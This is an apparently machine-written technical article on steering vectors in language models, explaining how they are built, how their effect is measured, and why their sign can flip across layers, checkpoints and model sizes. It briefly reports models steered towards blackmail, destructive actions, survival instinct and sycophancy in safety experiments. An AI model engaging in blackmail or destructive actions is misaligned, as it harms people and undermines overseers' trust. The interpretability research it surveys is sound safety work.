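# Polarity flips in steering vectors across model sizes, checkpoints and layers

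## Steering vectors and the sign of their effect

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's internal activations, while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Activations are the numbers the model computes between reading the input text and producing the next word. Adding a suitable list of numbers to them can make a model flatter its users more, refuse more requests, or prefer a small reward now to a large one later, with no retraining. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made one vector in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

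Researchers add a steering vector to get more of a behaviour and subtract it to get less, so they need to know the sign of its effect. The vector's name is a weak guide to that sign. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that adding a "calm" vector made blackmail rarer in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. While preparing its safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made destructive actions more common in an early version of that model. The contrast is puzzling, but it doesn't prove that the sign reversed, because the two experiments used different vectors and measured different behaviours.

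### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have thousands of entries. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, where several attention heads work in parallel to carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every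 token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Layers communicate by adding to the residual stream, so an experimenter can add a vector to it too, and later layers will process that vector along with the rest. Its effect on them is less certain. Information in the stream persists unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading information and adding back its negative.

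### Building a steering vector

The most common method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced. It starts from pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives an example for myopia, the preference for quick rewards. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the answers labelled A and B. One copy of the text ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The experimenter runs both copies through the model and records the residual stream at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. Braun used 250 pairs for each vector and chose layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat, where each activation has 4,096 numbers.

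The steering vector v is the mean of the activations with the behaviour minus the mean of the activations without it:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

An example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose that three impatient answers give the activations (4, 3), (5, 1) and (3, 2), and that their patient partners give (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so v = (3, 1). To steer, the experimenter replaces the activation h at each token by

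h + αv

where α is the coefficient. Its sign decides whether the vector is an addition or a subtraction, and its size sets the strength. A token at (2, 2) moves to (5, 3) with a coefficient of 1 and to (−1, 1) with a coefficient of −1. In CAA this happens at every token after the user's prompt, so the push continues for as long as the model writes.

The same coefficient α can steer with very different strength in two experiments, because its relative effect depends on the typical length of the activations. The vector (3, 1) has a length of about 3.2. If activations at the steered layer typically have a length of 32, a coefficient of 1 moves them by a tenth of their length. If they typically have a length of 320, it moves them by a hundredth. The scale of the residual stream changes with depth and from model to model, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports steering strength relative to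 the typical activation at the steered layer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) does much the same to compare one model at different points in its training.

Activation addition, the forerunner of CAA, uses a single pair of prompts, whereas CAA averages over hundreds of pairs, which removes much of the noise. Inference-time intervention (ITI) works on the outputs of individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Other methods use the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. A principal component has no inherent sign, and Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) point out in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* that the user must choose one by some further rule. A difference of means always points from the examples without the behaviour to those with it, so its sign is not ambiguous.

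The difference of means also has a mathematical argument behind it. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) showed that it is the single vector that, when added to every negative activation, minimises the mean squared distance to the positive partners. In their tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, it also worked best for most behaviours. When they steered towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the model gave the target answer an average probability of 86%, against 79% with a vector from a trained classifier and 64% with one from principal components. Late in 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* still adopts the difference of means as the simpler and well-supported choice, and *VIAS* uses it to build a separate direction for each value an organisation wants its model to follow.

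But the theorem is about distances between activations, not behaviour, and it gives no guarantee for any single example. In the toy case, the three pairs differ by (3, 2), (4, −1) and (2, 2), and the average of these differences, (3, 1), matches none of them.

### Two ways to measure the effect

With multiple-choice questions, the usual measure is the change in the log-odds of the target answer. When there are two answer letters, the log-odds are the logit of the letter that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other. Log-odds of 0 mean that the two are equally likely, while log-odds of 1 give the target answer a probability of 73% and log-odds of 2 give it 88%. The effect of steering on a question is the log-odds with the vector minus the log-odds without it.

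Some experimenters report the probability instead of the logit difference. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that this choice cannot change the sign of the effect on a single question, because probability always rises with the logit difference. They prefer the logit difference because it should be more linear in the activations. When effects are averaged over many questions, however, the average can be positive on one scale and negative on the other. Suppose steering moves the logit difference from 0 to 1 on one question and from 6 to 4 on another. The mean logit difference falls by 0.5, but the mean probability rises by about 11 percentage points, because the second question's probability stays close to 1.

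The second measure is a rating of free text. The model answers open questions with and without the vector, and another language model, the judge, scores how much of the behaviour each answer contains. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 do this on a scale from 1 to 10. In one test question, they suggested to Llama 2 that people should eat only dessert. With the sycophancy vector added at a coefficient of 2, the model called this a great idea, and at −2 it recommended a balanced diet. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100 and have the judge score coherence as well. This is useful because strong enough steering turns the output into nonsense, and a low score for the behaviour may then reflect only that incoherence.

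Judge ratings are closer than log-odds to what a user would see, but they are coarser. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that steering can change the probabilities of the relevant words while leaving them too rare to appear in sampled text, so the measured effect looks like zero. Log-odds capture such a shift, but only for one letter in an artificial format.

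### The response curve and its slope

Testing a steering vector at a single coefficient reveals little about its effect, so experimenters test several and plot the amount of the behaviour against the coefficient to get a response curve. Tan and colleagues used seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the average logit differences, and called the slope of the line steerability. A positive slope means that the vector has the intended effect, and a negative slope means that it has the opposite effect.

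The slope at a coefficient of zero is the easiest to interpret because it is the effect, per unit of coefficient, of a very small push on the unmodified model. If the slope is positive, adding a little of the vector increases the behaviour and subtracting a little decreases it. A negative slope means the reverse. Larger pushes may have different effects, and a line fitted over a wide range of coefficients combines them with the effects of small ones.

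Results for Llama 2 13B Chat, from Panickssery and colleagues, show why the distinction is needed. At coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour was:

| Behaviour | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Refusal and survival instinct rise from −1 to 0 and again from 0 to 1. Sycophancy is higher at 1 than at −1, so a fitted line slopes upwards, but adding the vector to the unsteered model lowered sycophancy by 0.03. With 50 test questions, a gap of that size may well be chance. Still, the fitted slope alone would suggest that the vector increases sycophancy, while comparing 0 with 1 would suggest that it reduces it.

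A single slope is a fair summary of a steering vector's effect only in some cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for five moral concerns, each at its best layer, and found nearly straight-line responses for all five, with slopes from 0.041 for authority to 0.239 for care. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found curves that were not straight, so a fitted slope need not agree with the effect at the strength a developer has chosen. There is some theoretical reason to expect that the curve at least keeps its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of a transformer, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shape as the coefficient grows. They mostly saw the same shape in tests on eleven real models, where a judge decided whether the concept was present.

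### From detecting a concept to controlling it

A steering vector can also serve as a detector. A linear probe is a direction used to score activations. The score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the activation and the direction. With v = (3, 1), the three impatient activations in the toy example score 15, 16 and 11, and the patient ones score 4, 5 and 3. The probe here is the difference of means, but researchers can also use logistic regression to fit a direction that separates the two groups as well as possible.

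Probes are usually graded by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Here the example with the concept scores higher in all nine comparisons, so the AUC is 1. If the activation that scored 11 had scored 4.5 instead, it would have been below the one that scored 5, and the AUC would be 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the direction points the wrong way as a detector.

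Most work on steering assumes that a direction that detects a concept can also be used to control it. For example, if activations of honest text lie further along a direction than activations of dishonest text, then pushing activations along that direction should make the model more honest. This assumption rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models encode many concepts as directions and that the distance along a direction gives the strength of the concept. Braun distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which this holds approximately for some concepts, from a strong version, in which it holds for all or nearly all concepts, and considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers.

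The assumption held for all seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues tested. Adding the vector raised GPT-4's ratings of the behaviour, and subtracting it lowered them. Part of the assumption also follows from arithmetic. Adding αv to an activation raises its probe score by α times the squared length of v, so in the toy example a coefficient of 1 raises the score of the token at (2, 2) from 8 to 18. At the steered layer, a positive coefficient therefore always makes the activation look more like the examples with the behaviour.

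However, this arithmetic applies only at that layer. Behaviour depends on the readout, which is how later layers turn the change into words, and AUC does not measure that. A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. In multiple-choice data, this could easily be the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the text ends in A or B, but start to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way up the layers. A data set in which the impatient answer was always B would produce a very good detector of the letter B. Experimenters prevent this by shuffling the letters, but they cannot shuffle every property that accompanies a concept. Torop and colleagues argue that some directions with a high AUC even reliably suppress the concept they detect.

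### Checkpoints

The readout also changes whenever the model does. Developers train a language model in stages and save versions called checkpoints along the way. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, two trillion tokens for Llama 2. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely; a common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward, for instance because a program confirms that a calculation is correct. The open model OLMo-3 went through these stages in this order. Its developers published the intermediate versions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues could study 17 checkpoints from pretraining and the versions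 after each later stage.

Each of these stages changes the model's weights, which changes both the activations used to compute a steering vector and the later layers that process it. A model of another size also has different weights. A developer who tests a vector on one set of prompts, at one layer and strength in one checkpoint, learns the sign of its average effect under those conditions. When can the developer rely on that sign for the next prompt, at another layer or strength, in a larger model, or after more training?

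## What counts as a polarity flip and how one can arise

A polarity flip is a change in the sign of a steering vector's average effect between two settings, such as two layers, model sizes, checkpoints or strengths. In each setting, the experimenter measures a behaviour with and without the vector and averages the difference over the same test inputs. The experimenter also estimates the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that average. The vector has flipped if one average is positive, the other is negative, and both are too many standard errors from zero for chance to be a likely explanation.

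Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of honest answers by 0.8 in one model, with a standard error of 0.1. If it lowers them by 0.5 in another model, with the same standard error, its polarity has flipped. If it lowers them by only 0.05, the effect has nearly disappeared and its sign is unclear. The distinction matters in practice because a safeguard that flips makes the model worse instead of just leaving it unchanged.

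A vector with a positive average effect can still steer in the opposite direction on some individual inputs. Those inputs are anti-steerable, but the vector hasn't flipped. An inverted steering vector isn't a flip either, because it detects a concept and suppresses it within one setting, while a flip is a change between two settings.

The two pushes also have to be of similar strength. Many response curves rise and then fall, so a coefficient of 2 may lie on the rising part of the curve in one model and beyond the peak in another. Comparing only that coefficient would then show opposite signs even if small pushes have the same effect in both models. Experimenters can avoid this by testing several strengths and expressing them relative to the size of a typical activation.

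### Re-extracted and transferred vectors

Models of different sizes usually have activations of different widths, and then they cannot share a steering vector. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries and those of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584, as Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. A vector from one therefore cannot be added to the activations of the other. Equal widths are not enough for two models to share a vector. Mistral-7B's activations also have 4,096 entries, but each model developed its own internal coordinates during training, so the seventeenth entry need not have the same role in Mistral as in Llama.

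A reported flip between two model sizes therefore concerns either a re-extracted vector or a transferred one. To re-extract a vector, the experimenter repeats the same extraction method in the second model with the same example pairs. To transfer one, the experimenter fits a map between the two models, such as a matrix that predicts the second model's activations on a text from the first model's activations on the same text, and applies the map to the vector.

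Re-extraction tests the recipe. If honesty vectors extracted from the same pairs work in both a small model and a large one, the recipe is robust, but a developer still doesn't know whether the small model's vector would work in the large model. Transferring the vector tests that directly. If the transferred vector has the wrong effect, however, the cause may be the map used to transfer it.

Checkpoints of one model normally have the same width, and their coordinates descend from a common set of weights, so an experimenter can add a vector from an old checkpoint to a new one without first mapping it to new coordinates. The experimenter can also re-extract the vector from the new checkpoint and test both versions, which can give conflicting results.

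### Results that only look like flips

A principal component has no inherent sign, so the software's rule for choosing one can reverse it between two models. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) compares the rules in common packages. Stata makes the sum of the entries positive, Matlab makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive, and R's princomp function makes the first entry non-negative. Given the direction (2, 2, −3), Stata and R would keep the signs and Matlab would reverse them. None of these rules depends on whether the component represents honesty or refusal, so components from two models can easily point in opposite directions.

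Steering software often uses the examples to choose the sign. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a framework that scores the positive and negative examples along the component and reverses the component if the negative ones score higher on average. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool with style sliders. A language model compares texts from the two ends of each component, and the tool reverses the slider if the label fits the wrong end.

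Such rules become unreliable when the principal component has little to do with the behaviour. In the toy example from the previous section, the first principal component of the three differences is roughly (1, −1.9), about 80 degrees from their mean. Im and Li saw the same thing in real activations for corrigibility, where positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component. The sign then depends on a small gap between two averages, and a different set of examples might reverse it.

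A difference of means avoids this problem, but swapped labels can still flip it. If a data set marks the patient answers as the myopic ones, or the code subtracts the two means in the wrong order, v becomes −v and every effect changes sign. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) attribute one of the six failed predictions in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* to a reversed sign convention. A swap is easy to catch by testing the vector as a detector on correctly labelled examples, where an AUC that should be 0.95 would be 0.05.

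If one model already shows a behaviour almost all the time, a steering vector can appear to flip between models when its effect is measured in probability but not in log-odds. For example, a test might have ten questions. In a large model, nine of them start at log-odds of 4 and the vector raises them to 5, while the tenth falls from 0 to −1. Each of the nine gains about 1.1 percentage points and the tenth loses 23, so the average probability falls by 1.3 points. In a small model, all ten questions start at 0, and the vector again adds 1 to nine of them and subtracts 1 from the tenth, so the average probability rises by 18 points. The average log-odds rise by 0.8 in both models, so the apparent flip comes entirely from where the questions started. Larger and more heavily trained chat models often start close to a ceiling on behaviours such as refusing dangerous requests, so this is a real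 risk when comparing sizes and checkpoints.

Strong steering can also lower a behaviour by damaging the output. Almost any large vector can do this, so a good control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) included this control in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, where they steered with function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. The prompts demonstrated English-to-Spanish translation for Llama-3.1-8B and changing verbs from present to past tense for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations and tried to restore the right behaviour by steering. Their reference was the improvement from replacing the activation at the answer position, in every remaining layer, with the one from a correct prompt.

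Relative to that reference, a random direction had an effect of −0.32 in Llama (95% confidence interval −0.50 to −0.17) and +0.18 in Qwen (0.09 to 0.27). These effects have opposite signs and both differ clearly from zero, so they would meet the statistical part of the definition, even though the directions have no meaning and the tasks were different. A flip is therefore interesting only if the vector's effect also differs clearly from that of random vectors.

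### A vector that follows the label

In a multiple-choice test, a steering vector may make the model more likely to choose a particular label, such as B, whatever that label means. If B is the honest answer in one test and the dishonest answer in another, the vector will seem to have flipped.

Shih and colleagues checked for this by remapping the labels. They gave the model two arbitrary labels, let the prompt determine which one stood for the right answer, and then exchanged the labels while keeping the task the same. Let d₀ be the change that steering causes in the lead of label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is right, and d₁ the same change when label 1 is right. A vector that represents "the right answer" should make d₀ positive and d₁ negative by the same amount. If it is tied to a label instead, d₀ and d₁ should be equal. The two parts are

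S = (d₀ − d₁)/2 and T = (d₀ + d₁)/2

where S follows the meaning and T follows the label.

For Qwen, S was −0.315 and T was −1.094. This gives a d₀ (T + S) of about −1.41 and a d₁ (T − S) of about −0.78, so steering pushed towards label 1 under both mappings. It made the right answer less likely when that answer was label 0 and more likely when it was label 1. A researcher who used one mapping for a small model and the other for a large model would report a flip, even though the vector pushed towards label 1 in both.

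For Llama, S was −0.250 and T was 0.225. S was therefore clearly negative in both models, so the part of the effect that followed the meaning worked slightly against the right answer. Confusion about the new labels is unlikely to explain this. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned mapping on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%, and S became more negative when the test included only pairs that the models solved under both mappings. These were function vectors for simple word tasks, so the numbers may not carry over to CAA vectors for honesty or refusal, but the same test can be used on those vectors and takes little compute.

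The same confusion can arise without answer letters. Agarwal and colleagues studied a common mistake in which a language model gets a calculation right except for writing a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse. They found a direction for writing a minus and subtracted it. In Llama-3.3-70B, this corrected many wrong minus signs in determinant calculations, but it also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs, while leaving all 72 correct plus signs intact. If they had named it the "error direction", it would have seemed to help on wrong answers and harm right ones, even though it controlled "minus" in both cases.

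### How often chance produces opposite signs

Many studies report one number per model and count how often the sign changes. Without error bars, these counts can mislead, because noise alone often reverses the measured sign of a small effect.

Suppose a vector has the same true effect in two models, equal to one standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, each measured effect has the right sign 84% of the time and the wrong sign 16% of the time. If the errors in the two models are also independent, the signs differ when exactly one measurement has the wrong sign, which happens in about 27% of comparisons (2 × 0.84 × 0.16). If the true effect is two standard errors, each measurement has the wrong sign only 2.3% of the time, and the signs differ in about 4% of comparisons.

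The stricter definition also requires each effect to be distinguishable from zero. At the usual 5% threshold, that means at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

| True effect in both models | Measured signs differ | Signs differ and both effects pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13% |
| 1 standard error | 27% | 0.05% |
| 2 standard errors | 4% | 0.004% |

A study of 40 behaviours in five models would involve 400 comparisons, because five models form ten pairs. If every true effect were positive and equal to one standard error, about 107 of these comparisons would show opposite signs, but probably none would meet the stricter definition.

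The sycophancy result from the previous section shows how easily real data can fall into this range. Adding the vector lowered the average probability by 0.03 over 50 questions. If the effect varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a guess, the standard error would be 0.2/√50, or about 0.028. The drop would then be roughly one standard error. Halving the standard error would take about 200 questions.

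A statistically significant difference can still have the wrong sign. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of experiments in language processing, discusses the chance of this, called the Type-S error. The chance grows as test sets and true differences get smaller. When the true effect is half a standard error, about 9% of significant results have the wrong sign.

The strict test can also miss real flips. If the true effect is two standard errors in one model and minus two in the other, both measurements pass the threshold with the correct signs only about a quarter of the time. At three standard errors, they do so 72% of the time. A study with few test questions has larger standard errors, so it may find no flips even if there are several.

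These calculations count only the noise from the test questions. The vector also depends on the example pairs used to build it, which adds further uncertainty. Azizi and colleagues, for instance, used 20 pairs per vector. Building the vector several times from different pairs would show whether its sign depends on which pairs are used.

### The effect of a small push

Some flips will remain after all these checks, and calculus shows what must have changed. Let B be the measured behaviour, such as the log-odds of an honest answer, and let h be the activation at the steered layer. The gradient g lists, for each entry of h, the rate at which B changes when that entry rises slightly and the others stay fixed.

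Steering with a small coefficient α changes the first entry of h by αv₁, which changes B by about αg₁v₁. The second entry contributes αg₂v₂, and so on. Adding up all the entries gives

change in B ≈ α(g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …) = α g·v

The dot product g·v is the slope of the response curve at a coefficient of zero. The gradient g is the readout in mathematical form. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses the same product to derive steering vectors and bounds the error from ignoring curvature.

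For a small push, then, the sign can change only if v or g changes. Take a readout g = (−1, 1), which means that the first entry lowers the behaviour and the second raises it. For v = (2, 1) the slope is

−1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1

and for v = (1, 2) it is

−1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = +1.

The two vectors have opposite effects even though they point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They are about 37 degrees apart, on either side of the line perpendicular to g.

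A change in the readout can also cause a flip. If v stays at (1, 2) and the readout reverses to g = (1, −1), the slope changes from +1 to −1. A smaller change can be enough. With v = (2, 1), changing the readout from (−1, 1) to (−1, 3) moves the slope from −1 to +1, even though the two readouts have a cosine similarity of 0.89.

The same numbers show how the old vector and a re-extracted one can disagree after training:

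| | Old checkpoint, g = (−1, 1) | New checkpoint, g = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old vector, v = (1, 2) | +1 | −1 |
| Re-extracted vector, v = (2, 1) | −1 | +1 |

The old vector's effect flips when the developer adds it to the new checkpoint. A vector re-extracted from the new checkpoint works as the old one did on the old checkpoint, because v and g have changed together. A study that reported only re-extracted vectors would correctly find no flip in the extraction recipe, but a developer who kept the old vector in a deployed system would steer the model the wrong way.

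The two quantities depend on different parts of the model. The layers up to the steered one produce the activations used to compute v, while the later layers and the activation they receive determine g. Fine-tuning that changed only later layers could therefore flip the vector's effect without changing the re-extracted vector. The vector's AUC would also stay the same because it is computed from the same activations, so a developer who monitored only the AUC would miss the flip.

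The gradient also varies between inputs, and the average effect is the dot product of v with the average gradient. If the slope along v is +1 on 60% of inputs and −1 on the rest, the average is +0.2. If training or a new set of prompts lowers that 60% to 40%, the average becomes −0.2, so the sign can flip without a sharp reversal inside the model.

### How similar is similar enough?

A high cosine between the steering vectors of two layers or checkpoints doesn't rule out a polarity flip, though researchers often take it as a sign that the direction has been preserved. The vector in the example flipped at a cosine of 0.8, and one in a real model could flip even at 0.99. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in absolute value. A steering vector isn't random, but it may still be nearly perpendicular to the gradient g, so that most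 of its effect comes from a small component along g. If its cosine with g were 0.05, a turn of three degrees could make that cosine negative, and the old and new vectors would still have a cosine of 0.999 with each other.

However, the vector would have to turn in exactly the wrong direction, and almost all turns in 4,096 dimensions barely affect its product with g. If training turned this vector in a random direction, it would have to turn it about 73 degrees to reverse the sign in one case out of six. Random drift should therefore rarely cause a flip as long as the cosine stays high. A flip between two similar vectors would suggest that training had changed something the behaviour depends on, or that the effect was very weak to begin with.

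### Larger pushes

Steering in practice uses pushes large enough to change what the model writes, and over that distance the slope can change. The next term of the approximation accounts for this:

change in B ≈ sα + ½cα²

Here s = g·v is the slope at zero and c is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the coefficient grows. With a slope of 2 and a curvature of −1, the change is 2α − ½α². It is 1.5 at a coefficient of 1, peaks at 2 when the coefficient is 2, returns to zero at 4 and falls to −2.5 at 5. So the vector promotes the behaviour at moderate strength and suppresses it at high strength, although neither v nor the model has changed.

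Subtracting the vector gives a change of −2.5 at a coefficient of −1, which is larger in magnitude than the gain of 1.5 at +1, and a change of −6 at −2. The vector would therefore suppress the behaviour strongly when subtracted but promote it only rather weakly when added. A developer who tests only subtraction would learn little about the effect of adding the vector at a large coefficient.

Azizi and colleagues describe the curvature in all directions at once with a matrix they call the steering Hessian. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, accounts for the changing slope by averaging the gradient at several points between the unsteered and the fully steered activation. The total effect is the coefficient times the average slope between those two activations. In the example, the slope falls steadily from 2 at a coefficient of 0 to −2 at a coefficient of 4, so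 the average slope and the total effect are both zero.

A fall at high strength can also come from the choice of measure. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their simplified transformer, the probability of most single tokens rises, peaks and then falls as the coefficient grows, including tokens that belong to the target concept. A few tokens keep rising and end up with most of the probability. A measure based on one token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, may therefore reverse while positive sentiment continues to rise.

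One result from Shih and colleagues suggests that the slope at zero may not predict the effect of a realistic push well. Their function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The natural change is the difference in activations between a correct and a shuffled prompt. At full length, the vectors achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Shortened to the natural length, they achieved about 1% and 2%.

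Shih and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that the gradient responds to, which should bring g·v close to zero. At full length, the Qwen vector kept its whole effect, and the Llama vector's effect fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. They call the test inconclusive because rounding errors exceeded a limit they had set in advance. If the result holds, the sign of g·v is a guide to the effect of weak steering but may be of little use for vectors at full length.

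### Components that oppose a signal

The readout g combines the direct effect of the steering vector v on the logits with the effects of later heads and feed-forward layers, each of which may respond to v by adding something to the residual stream. For a small push, the total effect is the sum of these contributions, and some of the responses can have negative effects. Suppose the direct effect is +1, the helpful responses add 2 and the opposing ones subtract 2.5, for a total of +0.5. If training makes the opposing responses 30% stronger, they subtract 3.25 and the total becomes −0.25, so the polarity flips even though every component still pushes in the same direction as before.

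In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found two heads that oppose a signal. The heads are in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with unrelated names.

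Wang and colleagues found three heads, which they called name movers, that attend to the names in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Replacing any of the three reduced the right name's lead. Two other heads, in layers 10 and 11, also attend to the names but lower their logits, so replacing them increased the lead. Wang and colleagues called these negative name movers and guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would help because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

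A year later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that the head in layer 10 does much the same thing on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of the model predict "love" again, because the word has just occurred. In response to that prediction, the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism, copy suppression, accounted for 77% of the head's effect on a large sample of web text.

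A steering vector that raised the logit of a word already in the prompt could trigger the same response. The head would then oppose the vector, and the opposition would grow as the vector raised the logit further. In the sentences about Mary and John, though, the negative heads reduced the signal for the right name without reversing it, and the model's top prediction did not change. Neither team added a steering vector.

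The balance may differ between model sizes. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in the larger GPT-2 Medium, and weaker forms of it in the Pythia models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports only one active negative name mover in GPT-2 Medium for the same task. That head may also be more selective than those in the small model, lowering the wrong name without interfering with the right one. If so, a push on the right name would meet less resistance in the larger model than in the small one. This difference could flip a weak effect, but nobody has traced a flip between sizes to these heads.

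### Compensation by other layers

Later parts of a model can also compensate for a change without being built to oppose it. McDougall and colleagues disabled the three name movers in GPT-2 small and found that later heads partly restored the correct name's lead. The negative heads accounted for 39% of this recovery because they had less to suppress. Other heads, which normally contribute little, began to copy the name.

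The 2026 study of plus and minus signs found compensation in much larger models. Agarwal and colleagues tested five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and on integration by parts, a calculus method that often requires a minus sign. They replayed each model's written solution up to the sign being tested and measured how much each layer favoured the sign the model had written. In most cases the decision came in the last quarter of the layers.

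Removing the minus direction from a single layer usually made little difference, because other layers wrote the same sign. Removing it from five layers at once had a large effect in some models. In Llama-3.3-70B, it reduced the wrong sign's lead by 4.3 logits on determinants and by 7.1 on integration by parts. In Qwen-2.5-72B, by contrast, two late layers pushed towards a minus whatever the model was writing, while a layer between them pushed the other way, most strongly when the model wrote a plus.

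Agarwal and colleagues then steered by subtracting the minus direction at the layers that mattered most. On integration by parts, the strongest steering changed 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in Llama but only 4 of 108 in Phi-4-14B. On determinants, the sign Phi wrote led by a median of 17.8 logits, and about 15 layers contributed to this lead. Disabling those layers one after another reduced it by only 1.3 logits. A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs across all the models, so the successes did not come from just disturbing the models.

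In Phi, the effect vanished rather than flipped. Stronger interventions reduced the minus sign's lead, as intended, but the lead was too large for the written sign to change. Compensation of this kind can cancel an effect, but it would have to overcorrect to reverse it. The results come from replayed solutions and were measured at one token, so they don't cover anything the model might do later in an answer.

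A model can also compensate in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards subjects unrelated to the question. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while steered towards body positions, it began to write about standing and sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the vector was still active. A judge gave its first attempt 0 out of 100 and its second 75.

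Llama-3.3-70B went off topic and then corrected itself in 3.8% of its steered answers, and four smaller models did so in fewer than 1% of theirs. Without steering, no model restarted an answer in 7,892 trials. The recovery depends partly on the words already written, since an unsteered model continuing from an off-topic opening also corrected itself in some cases. The product g·v at one token can't capture that, because each word the model writes becomes input for the next. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track when it went off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%. A rating of the complete answer would therefore show a weaker steering effect than a measurement at the first few words, and the gap would depend on the model and the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether the large model recovered more often because of its size, its architecture or its training.

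## Inputs on which a vector works backwards

A steering vector can push many inputs the wrong way and still look normal in a summary of results, unlike an inverted steering vector. Suppose its effects on 500 questions follow a normal distribution with a mean of +0.5 log-odds and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the mean is about 0.045, so the average is about eleven standard errors above zero and the vector seems to work. Yet it lowers the log-odds on 31% of the questions, which makes them anti-steerable.

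### The first measurements

Tan and colleagues introduced anti-steerability in 2024, when published results for steering vectors were mostly averages. They built CAA vectors for 40 data sets in two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most of the data sets come from a large collection of questions written by a language model, with 1,000 questions for each trait, such as power-seeking, survival instinct or an interest in music. For each trait, the researchers used 40% of the questions to build the vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and the remaining half to test it. They then fitted a slope to each test question's logit differences at the seven coefficients, and called the question anti-steerable if the slope was negative.

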